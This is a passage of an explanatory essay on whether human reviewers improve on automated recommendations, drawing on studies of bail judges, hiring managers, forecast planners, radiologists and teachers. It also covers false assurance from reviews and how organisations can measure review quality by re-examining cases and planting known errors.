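Neither the AI's explanations nor its stated confidence made a significant difference on average. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested a language model that correctly identified 90% of false political headlines. Showing people its verdicts did not significantly improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas showing them fact checks written by people did. The 90% figure does not measure how the model judged true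 headlines.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Their paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, first released in December 2025, is a reanalysis of the same 74 papers. They found that a typical study lasted one session, had about 30 trials and never told participants the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any conditions with such feedback.

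Studies with feedback tended to report better results than those without (a difference in g of 0.34), though the range of plausible values just includes zero. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people working with the AI did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), although this estimate comes from only 24 results and its plausible range also includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. A reasonable interpretation is that people can use an explanation only if they can find out when it is misleading.

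None of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between them may account for the pattern. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. In three studies with data on individual trials, they also found that people learned over time to side with a better AI when they had useful signals.

Learning to side with a better AI can eliminate the loss, but people can improve on the AI only if they learn which of its answers to doubt. The fact-checking participants knew how confident the AI was in each answer and saw the right answer after every statement. After 30 or 40 rounds, they were faster but at most slightly more accurate. The AI gave them no explanations, so their results are consistent with Berger and colleagues' finding that feedback alone does little.

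## What happens when people override automated recommendations at work?

Hiring managers, judges and sales planners know their work better than most volunteers know the task in an experiment, and they often have information that the system lacks. In the workplaces described here, a system recommends a decision and a person makes the final one. An override is any final decision that differs from the recommendation.

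We can also state the break-even rule as the share of overrides that must be right. Ignoring the reviewer's time, that share is M / (L + M). It is one half when the stakes are equal and three quarters when a wrong override loses three times as much as a right one gains.

### Hiring and bail

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015, revised 2017), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires.

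The median worker in these jobs stayed only 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training, so Hoffman and colleagues measured the quality of a hire mainly by how long the person stayed. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%. The researchers counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. On average, managers made about 22% of the possible exceptions. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter.

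The firms' data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this error is less likely.

The researchers also compared applicants hired as exceptions with those whom the same manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red hire, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer than the yellow hire, a difference that could be due to chance.

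These averages don't directly give the share of exceptions that were right, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that workers leave at a constant rate. A red hire would then outlast the passed-over green one about 47% of the time, and a yellow hire about 49% of the time, so the typical exception did slightly more harm than good.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that judges who overrode a bail algorithm's recommendations did more harm than if they had followed them. The study took place in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where bail judges decide whether defendants go free or stay in jail before trial. Each judge receives a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The detailed figures come from the 2023 working paper, which has the same main findings and covers 37,855 cases and 62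 judges.

Some judges are simply willing to release more people than others, and a strict judge may override the algorithm without misjudging anyone's risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 85% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or faced a new arrest. (They had to estimate what detained defendants would have done, which they could do because the court assigned cases to strict and lenient judges more or less at random.)

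The judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, to about 16%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, while 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, points out that 62 judges is a small sample. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so luck can't explain all the differences between them.

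The working paper's figures allow a rough count of right and wrong overrides. Per 1,000 cases:

| Algorithm's recommendation | Overrides | Right in hindsight | Wrong in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain (160 cases) | 86 released | 61 | 25 |
| Release (840 cases) | 101 detained | 10 | 91 |

In total, about 38% of the overrides were right. The bottom row is the least certain because it depends on a small difference between two estimates. The number of justified detentions could be anywhere from zero to about 23.

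Misconduct and needless detention are different harms, so it may be wrong to weigh them equally. But no single weighting justifies both sets of overrides, the judges' extra releases and their extra detentions. The extra releases did more good than harm only if misconduct is less than about 2.4 times as bad as needless detention (61 divided by 25). The extra detentions did so only if misconduct is more than about nine times as bad, or 3.4 times if we take the most favourable count of 23.

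The releases were right 71% of the time, but that doesn't prove the judges were skilled, because by the same rough arithmetic about 81% of all the people the algorithm recommended detaining would have caused no trouble. A judge who picked among them at random might have done just as well.

### Overrides that helped

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those likely to do worse than the algorithm and those more likely to beat it. Compared with the algorithm, the better group lowered misconduct by 1.5 percentage points and the worse group raised it by 3.5. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar risk scores. In signal detection terms, the better judges seem to have had higher sensitivity rather than a stricter criterion.

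The better and worse judges probably differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct. Experience made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the better group. Former police officers were less likely to be in that group, and no other background made a detectable difference.

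Overrides did some good in three of the four British-based companies that Fildes and Goodwin (2007) studied in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. Software forecast the demand for each product, and planners could adjust the figure. The data cover more than 60,000 forecasts. In the three companies, a food manufacturer, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. (The fourth, a retailer, is a special case that we return to below.)

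Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners are wary of making large adjustments because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Planners therefore make one only when they have good information, such as news of an event that the software has no data on. They seemed to make some of the small adjustments mainly to show that they were doing their job. Fear of embarrassment may thus have led planners to apply a strict criterion to large adjustments, which is what a reviewer of a fairly accurate system needs.

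Downward adjustments also helped much more than upward ones. If the companies had banned only upward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) attributes the difference to a general bias towards optimism.

More than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, so at most two thirds can have helped. The true share must be lower, because an adjustment in the right direction can still go too far. Suppose a planner raises a forecast from 600 units to 650. If demand turns out to be 610, the planner was right to expect more than 600, but the error grows from 10 units to 40. The adjustment helps only if demand exceeds 625. We can't tell from these figures whether more than half of the upward adjustments reduced the error.

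These studies compare decisions that people made in their normal work, whereas *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car-parts retailer. The retailer managed its products with a data-driven tool that its merchants could override. Their overrides significantly reduced profits on average, but this result doesn't show how many of the overrides were right. The effect also varied over a product's life cycle. We would expect merchants to help most when a part is new and the tool has little sales history to learn from.

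People can also make better decisions than an algorithm. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment in which analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency randomly received lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. The managers weren't overriding a recommendation, so the result doesn't show how often overrides succeed.

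### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in the 1950s that simple formulas often predict at least as well as experts, also described when to ignore a formula. If an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg, it makes sense to ignore the equation. A broken leg is too rare for the equation to include, but it is almost enough on its own to predict that he won't go.

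Few facts are strong enough to overcome odds of 9 to 1 that the professor is going out. Such a fact has to be more than nine times as likely if he is staying at home as if he is going out. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but a report that he looked tired at lunch doesn't.

Some errors are so obvious that a reviewer can catch them at a glance, without outside information. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook whose price automatic pricing had raised to $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for a penny.

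Reviewers who catch every real exception can still lower accuracy if they also see exceptions that aren't there. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations. In ten cases, a "broken leg" (a decisive fact the system doesn't know) makes the recommendation wrong, and the reviewer corrects all ten. The system is right in 90% of the other 990 cases, but the reviewer imagines a broken leg in 3% of them and overrides about 30 more recommendations. Of these, about 27 were right and three were wrong. Only 13 of the 40 overrides are therefore correct, and accuracy falls. If the reviewer imagined a broken leg in only 1% of ordinary cases, about 11 overrides would be right and nine wrong, a small gain.

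People may find too many exceptions because it is easy to explain an event after it has happened. Fildes and Goodwin describe planners who attributed a jump in sales to customers stocking up before a price rise. When a similar price rise the year before produced no jump, the planners blamed high interest rates. Fildes and Goodwin also retell a story about the day in 2003 when news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture. The price of US government bonds rose, then fell half an hour later, and a news channel used the capture to explain both movements. A planner who can explain every random swing will find a reason to adjust almost any forecast, and the planners in the four companies adjusted 75% of theirs on average.

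A vivid event can also affect people's decisions about unrelated cases. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime. The arrest revealed almost nothing about the next defendant in court. Yet the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the following four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

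Court officers who prepared the bail reports could recommend overriding the algorithm, and did so in about 8% of cases. The judges overrode it in 18%, so more than half of their overrides must have been ones the officers had not recommended. The judges may have had good reasons for some of these that the officers missed, but the results suggest that for many they did not.

### Aims that the measure leaves out

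An override that looks wrong may be right by a standard the researchers didn't measure. A manager might hire someone likely to leave early because that person will do excellent work in the meantime.

Planners at a retailer studied by Fildes and Goodwin often adjusted forecasts to keep stock from running out rather than to predict demand. They might, for example, deliberately raise a forecast of 500 units to 550. Their upward adjustments increased the average error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of those adjustments were too large or in the wrong direction, but Fildes and Goodwin acknowledge that measuring them against actual sales was unfair. They still criticise the planners for never deciding how much risk of running out was acceptable or checking whether their adjustments led to too much stock. Colleagues could also easily mistake the raised figures for forecasts of likely sales.

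Hoffman and colleagues used data on output per hour for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms to test the objection that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for better workers. If so, managers who made more exceptions should have hired more productive people, but the researchers found no sign of this. Workers hired by managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher completed 0.11 fewer tasks per hour, against an average of 8.4, a difference that could be due to chance. The data rule out all but a tiny gain in productivity. They don't cover every quality a manager might care about, but these employees worked alone on a single task, which leaves less room for unmeasured strengths such as teamwork.

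In the bail study, the law limits the objection because judges may consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also weighted each offence by its cost to society, in case judges cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others. With this weighting, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same as before. The judges also didn't seem to be trading accuracy for racial fairness. About a third produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same risk, but these tended to be the more accurate judges. In case judges were favouring some defendants for other reasons, the researchers looked separately at groups defined by race, age, education and severity of charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

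These checks make it unlikely that a legitimate aim explains the results, but judges may also want to avoid blame. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a release goes wrong.

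Reviewers may also worry about how relying on a machine makes them look. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants could revise their answers when an AI they knew to be 85% accurate disagreed with them. Those given a reason to worry about their image followed the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower, or about 60 fewer right answers for every 100 extra refusals. By the paper's rough estimate, the answers people kept in those extra refusals were right only about 25% of the time. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a similar effect among workers on an online job platform, who relied on AI recommendations about 14% less when they were concerned about their image.

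Overriding a recommendation to serve an aim that wasn't measured is therefore excusable only if the organisation, or the public it serves, shares that aim. The retailer wanted to avoid empty shelves, so that aim could excuse an override. A judge's wish to avoid criticism doesn't excuse detaining someone, because defendants and the public gain nothing from a detention made for that reason.

### Which overrides were quick?

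The hiring, bail and forecasting studies don't record how long each override took, but their settings give some idea.

The bail decisions come closest to quick reviews. Judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. Nobody timed how long judges spent on the report, but they probably took more than a few seconds because they had to decide the whole case, including any conditions of release.

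The retailer's planners must have been quick on average. Four people were responsible for over 26,000 forecasts a week, so even if they had done nothing else for 40 hours, they would have had about 22 seconds for each. They adjusted about 8% of the forecasts and may have spent longer on those. By contrast, the drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. Even there, some adjustments may have been hasty. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in such meetings tend to adjust the forecasts they see first and approve the later ones unchanged as they tire.

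The hiring managers were the most deliberate, with interviews and CVs to draw on and days or weeks to choose. Their overrides still did slightly more harm than good on average, so extra time and private information don't guarantee better decisions.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether requests for default judgments met a list of requirements. Courts can grant these judgments when the person being sued doesn't respond. Reviewers with an AI assistant that supplied citations took 24–34% less time and were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than people working alone. The study compared assisted reviewers with unaided ones, not with the assistant's own answers, so it doesn't show whether reviewers were right when they disagreed with the assistant.

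## Can a review create false assurance?

When a reviewer lets an output stand, the decision stays the same, but other people may trust it more. An engineer who hears that reviewers passed 98% of last month's outputs may stop looking for faults, and an auditor may skip the files marked "reviewed". They have *false assurance* if they are more confident than the review justifies.

### What a pass is worth

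The wrong outputs that pass are the ones the reviewer missed, a share e·(1 − h) of the total. The right outputs that pass are the ones the reviewer didn't falsely flag, a share (1 − e)·(1 − f). This gives:

chance of error after a pass = e·(1 − h) / [e·(1 − h) + (1 − e)·(1 − f)]

If a system is wrong 5% of the time, our usual reviewer (h = 0.6, f = 0.05) passes about 923 of 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. An output that passes therefore has a 2.2% chance of being wrong, down from 5%. A cursory reviewer (h = 0.1, f = 0.01) passes about 986, of which 45 are wrong, so the chance of error falls only to 4.6%. A record marked "reviewed" doesn't distinguish between the two reviews, just as a doctor's signature on a Cigna denial doesn't show how long the doctor looked at it.

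| Reviewer (system wrong 5% of the time) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Outputs passed | Chance of error after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our usual reviewer | 60% | 5% | 92.3% | 2.2% |
| The same reviewer with the best cutoff for this system | 27% | 0.6% | 98.1% | 3.7% |
| Cursory reviewer | 10% | 1% | 98.6% | 4.6% |
| The four-second reviewer from the worked example | 0.7% | 0.03% | 99.9% | 4.97% |

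A change that improves decisions can weaken the assurance a review provides. As we saw earlier, a stricter cutoff for rejecting outputs improves accuracy when a system is wrong this rarely. But it also lets more wrong outputs through, so a pass is weaker evidence that an output is correct.

A manager could easily mistake the "outputs passed" figure for the system's accuracy. The cursory reviewer passes 98.6% of outputs, but the system is right 95% of the time. Less careful review raises the pass rate, which makes the system look more accurate.

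The word "reviewed" may also cover outputs that the reviewer overrode. Only 39% of the outputs our usual reviewer flags are wrong, so 61% of the decisions the reviewer changes end up wrong. Someone who reads only "reviewed" on a file can't tell whether the chance of error is 2.2% or 61%.

People may trust a review to lower the chance of error from 5% to 1%. To justify that confidence, a reviewer with a 1% false-alarm rate would have to catch 81% of errors.

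### How a review without false alarms can add errors

A reviewer who never raises a false alarm can still do harm if the review changes how other people behave. The earlier formulas leave out this effect, so they may show lost time as the only downside of such a review.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 500 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 10% of the errors and raises no false alarms, so 450 errors take effect. Because the system's makers know that someone looks at every output, they start to test new versions less thoroughly. The error rate rises from 5% to about 5.6%, or 556 errors. The reviewer catches 56 of them and 500 take effect, as many as before the review existed. An 11% relative rise in the error rate has cancelled the benefit of the review, and a larger rise would leave the organisation worse off than with no review.

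If every caught error is corrected, a relative rise of h/(1 − h) in the system's error rate cancels the benefit of a review that catches a share h of errors. At a catch rate of 60%, the error rate would have to rise by 150%, for example from 5% to 12.5%, and the makers would probably notice that. A much smaller rise would cancel a weak review.

The benefit can also disappear if people who check decisions later become less careful. Suppose auditors catch half of all errors, and the organisation adds the same review as before, which catches 10% of errors before they reach the auditors. If the auditors relax and catch only 40% of the errors that reach them, the share getting through rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. If their catch rate falls to 44.4%, the review makes no difference. Smaller changes can also combine to cancel the benefit, as when the system's error rate rises from 5% to 5.25%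 and the auditors' catch rate drops from 50% to 47%. With a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, only 40% would get through even if the auditors caught none, which is still fewer than the 50% that get through without a review.

The auditors' catch rate can fall even if they haven't relaxed. Suppose the reviewer catches only glaring errors, which the auditors would have caught anyway. Of every 100 errors, the reviewer catches 10, and the auditors find 40 of the remaining 90. Their catch rate drops from 50% to 44.4%, and the review has achieved nothing because the same 50 errors get through.

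It also makes sense for auditors to relax somewhat if a review removes 60% of the errors, because an hour of auditing then finds fewer of them and the auditors may do more good elsewhere. The mistake is to trust the cursory reviewer's approval as much as the better reviewer's.

### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

Reviewers may miss errors partly because they trust the system more than they would trust a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, which of them were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or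 an AI grading system, chosen at random, and then asked what mark the teacher would give.

With the harsh mark, teachers who thought a colleague had graded the work ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought an AI had graded it. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, the estimated difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. With the lenient mark, the difference was not significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

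The harsh mark was three points too low, so teachers left roughly 46% of the error in place when they attributed it to a colleague and 53% when they attributed it to an AI. The AI label made things worse, but most of the shortfall was there without it, even though the list of correct answers practically gave the fair mark away. (The study measured how far the final marks were from the fair mark and not how many teachers corrected the error, so we can't read a catch rate from it.)

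Goulas and colleagues suggest that an AI's harshness was more persuasive because teachers took it as a sign of competence. This explanation is tentative, because the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks. It is also in tension with their finding that teachers on average rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions. The persuasive effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain.

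Older research on *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system instead of thinking a case through, supports the same conclusion. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes simulations in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions, and a study in which a flawed system led radiologists to miss cancers. Yet the article argues that people now do more damage by overruling good systems than by following bad ones. This is consistent with the experiments described earlier, including one in which Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight.

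The same reviewer can miss most wrong outputs and also overturn correct ones. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, and its reviewer catches 10% of the wrong outputs but overturns 5% of the right ones. The review lowers accuracy from 95% to 90.75%, and an output that passes review still has a 4.7% chance of being wrong.

### Does a better machine make people try less?

Reviewers might also look less carefully because they expect to find less. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this effect. In the model, an AI finds the best option with some probability, and a person can also work to find it. The person's work matters only when the AI has found nothing, so the better the AI, the less the person gains from working.

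In the simplest version, the person wants the same thing as the organisation and puts in just enough effort to succeed with probability 1 − E. The chance that at least one of them finds the best option is then:

E + (1 − E)²

With an AI that succeeds 20% of the time, the person succeeds 80% of the time and the combined chance of success is 84%. With an AI that succeeds 50% of the time, the combined chance drops to 75%, because the person's loss of effort outweighs the AI's improvement. With an AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the combined chance is 84% again. An organisation might therefore prefer a worse AI to a middling one, and Athey and colleagues show that it might even limit an AI's performance deliberately so that people keep making an effort.

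That conclusion depends on how much people's effort falls as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues prove that a better AI is always beneficial if effort falls slowly enough, but their paper has no data on how fast it falls. The AI in their basic model also never gives a wrong answer, so the person supplies missing answers instead of catching mistakes.

If a system's error rate halves, more errors will get through review only if reviewers miss more than twice the share they missed before. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. Before the improvement, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and raises no false alarms lets errors through in 4% of cases. After it, the reviewer would have to catch fewer than 20% of errors to let more through.

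The best-known experiment on the subject is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and decide which applicants had the mathematical ability for an interview. He took the right answers from test scores. Some recruiters worked alone. Others saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and Dell'Acqua told them which kind they had. The main results come from the last 32 applications, after a practice phase with feedback.

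Recruiters who worked alone spent about 20 seconds on each application, so this is one of the few experiments run at roughly the speed of a quick review. The weaker AI, at 75%, made recruiters work harder, and they spent 9 or 10 seconds longer on each application. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those working alone, so the stronger AI didn't measurably reduce their effort. The number of sections they opened in each application hardly differed either.

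The results for accuracy are weaker. Dell'Acqua combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence into a score from 1 to 10, and recruiters scored higher with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI. That difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06, depending on the adjustments). The share of correct decisions did not differ significantly (p = 0.52).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right about 72% of the time alone, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the stronger AI. He quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with the stronger AI made worse decisions than those with "low-quality AI or no AI at all". The data don't support the second half of that claim, since recruiters with the stronger AI did slightly better than those without AI.

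Collins also points out that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time by itself. The recruiters using it followed about 74% of its recommendations, so they rejected about 26% when only 15% were wrong. Collins suspects that the difference in accuracy would disappear if the experiment were repeated, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also notes that the instructions in effect described the better AI's past performance as "very good" and the other's as good, so it isn't clear whether recruiters responded to the percentages or to these descriptions.

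In the fact-checking experiment, too, people spent less time when the AI was confident, and the quality of their own information fell only slightly. People do adjust their effort to the AI, but neither experiment shows a change nearly large enough to make a better system produce more errors.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

There is much firmer evidence that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In the laboratory experiment that made it widely known, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

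Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a hospital. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a breast-screening service, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

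Cancer was more common in the laboratory than in the clinic, but the radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that knowing this should have made them less careful than in the clinic. A perfect comparison is impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half their real patients had cancer.

The difference affects how reassuring a pass should be. Radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a gap that could be due to chance. If 1% of cases are cancers, a case that passes has a 0.17% chance of being cancer at the laboratory rates and a 0.38% chance at the clinic rates. An organisation that tests its reviewers on a batch in which half the outputs are wrong may therefore think a pass is more than twice as reassuring as it is.

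Still, rarer errors don't make a better system worse overall. In the first laboratory experiment, targets became 50 times rarer and the share that people missed rose about fourfold, but the number missed per 1,000 images fell from 35 to 3. The review removes a smaller share of the initial risk, but that risk has fallen by much more.

Most of the effect seems to come from the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding that people require more evidence before they report a rare target, while their ability to tell targets from everything else changes little. A reviewer checking an accurate system is right to require some of this extra evidence, as we calculated earlier. Requiring it becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, or when other people treat the resulting passes as strong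 evidence that the decisions are correct.

Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which the effect appeared only when people found out after each case whether they had been right, and so learned how rare the targets were. Many reviewers of automated decisions never hear how a case turned out, which might protect them from the effect. But if their employer tells them that the system is 99% accurate, they know that errors are rare.

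The effect may be worse for reviewers with vague instructions. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for particular objects and also for anything in a broad category. They missed 23% of the category targets when both kinds were equally common, and 37.5% when the category targets were rarer. A clerk checking a claim for "anything wrong" is searching for a very broad category.

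Researchers have had trouble getting rid of the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including forcing people to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets.

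### Do people relax because someone else is checking?

In hospitals, two nurses are supposed to verify the dose of a risky drug separately before one of them gives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the checks, the second nurse already knew what the first had found, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. Managers who looked only at the completion rate might have been falsely reassured.

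Reviewers can also skip most of a check. In a hospital simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. The most common step was checking the dosage, which fewer than half of them did.

Some of the evidence is positive. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* links double-checking to a 30% lower risk of omitted doses, but it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether two checkers make fewer errors than one. This was partly because most of the studies hadn't established whether the checks were independent.

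These studies suggest that a second checker who knows the first one's answer may add little. They don't show whether the first nurse becomes careless because a second is coming, which we need to know for our calculations. Wolfe's experiments are a little more relevant. In one of the seven attempts, two people searched together, and they found no more of the rare targets. But that result doesn't show whether people relied on their partner or simply missed the same things.

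In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at a nuclear site can make it less secure. One guard may assume that another will deal with a threat, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. An added guard may also be a thief's accomplice. Sagan's case rests on organisational theory and examples, so it shows how the harm could happen but not how often it does or how large it is.

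The claim that a system's makers relax once they know someone reviews its outputs is also plausible, but it rests mostly on argument, whereas experiments have measured reviewers' misses directly. The strength of the argument also depends on how many errors the makers think the reviewer catches. Makers who know that the reviewer catches only 10% of errors have little reason to change their habits, because preventing an error is worth only 10% less to them than before. If they believe that the reviewer catches 60%, preventing an error seems worth 60% less, so much of the danger comes from makers who overestimate the review.

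Such a change would be hard to detect. The 11% rise in errors that cancels the benefit of our weak review would take a system's error rate from 5% to about 5.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small, an auditor would need to check about 25,000 outputs from before the review began and 25,000 from after.

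## How can an organisation tell whether its reviews add value?

Overrides are easy to count, but an organisation can't tell from the count whether they helped. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time and each case has only two possible answers. A perfect reviewer reverses only the wrong outputs, so the override rate is 5% and accuracy is 100%. A reviewer who reverses 5% of cases at random has the same override rate, but accuracy falls to 90.5%, because 19 out of 20 random reversals change a right output to a wrong one.

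In our symbols:

override rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f

Many combinations of h and f give the same override rate, so the rate can only limit the range of possible values for each. If reviewers override 1% of this system's outputs, they catch at most a fifth of its errors. If they override 8%, at least three in eight overrides are mistaken.

A high approval rate is just as ambiguous, because it can come from a good system or from reviewers who barely look. When Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, examined recruitment software, employers said that hiring managers reviewed the software's scores and chose the candidates themselves. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' results or answers, so they rubber-stamped those scores or never intervened.

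### Examining some cases again

A review changes a decision only when the reviewer overrides the system. The most direct check is therefore to take a random sample of overrides and have someone decide those cases from scratch, with enough time and without knowing which answer came from the system.

Suppose our usual reviewer (h = 0.6, f = 0.05) handles 20,000 outputs a month from the system with a 5% error rate and overrides 1,550 of them. A fuller examination of 200 overrides shows that 77, or about 39%, were right. The *standard error*, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value, is about 3.4 percentage points. The true share is almost certainly below one half, so at equal stakes the overrides do more harm than good.

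Missed errors are harder to count. In the same month the reviewer passes 18,450 outputs, of which 400 are wrong. Checking a random sample of 400 passed outputs would find about nine errors. With so few, the catch rate could be anywhere between about 47% and 81%. An organisation needs this estimate to judge how far people should trust a pass, but not to tell whether the overrides help.

The ICO's *Human review* asks organisations to log each override with the reasons for it, and to have a way of overturning the decisions of "one rogue human reviewer". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies select outputs at random and record whether and how people reviewed each one, and what defects later came to light. Such records can mislead if a company sends its riskiest outputs to reviewers, because the reviewed outputs may then contain more defects than the rest even when the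 reviews help.

The fuller examination can also be wrong. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 language models review chip-design code and used simulations to determine which designs were faulty. Closer inspection showed that six of the 120 designs labelled faulty worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of all the faults the models had seemed to miss.

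### Planting errors

An organisation can estimate h more quickly by planting known errors among real outputs and counting how many the reviewer flags. If the reviewer catches 60 out of 100, the standard error is:

√(h·(1 − h)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.049

That is about 5 points, so the true catch rate probably lies between 50% and 70%. Halving the uncertainty takes 400 planted errors.

The formula assumes that each error is an independent test. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors, ten in each of ten psychology papers. A reviewer who misunderstands a paper may miss several of its errors. If the correlation between results within a paper were 0.2 (an invented figure), the 100 errors would be equivalent to about 36 independent ones, and the standard error would rise to about 8 points. Correcting for this correlation can determine whether a finding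 holds, as the title of *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) indicates.

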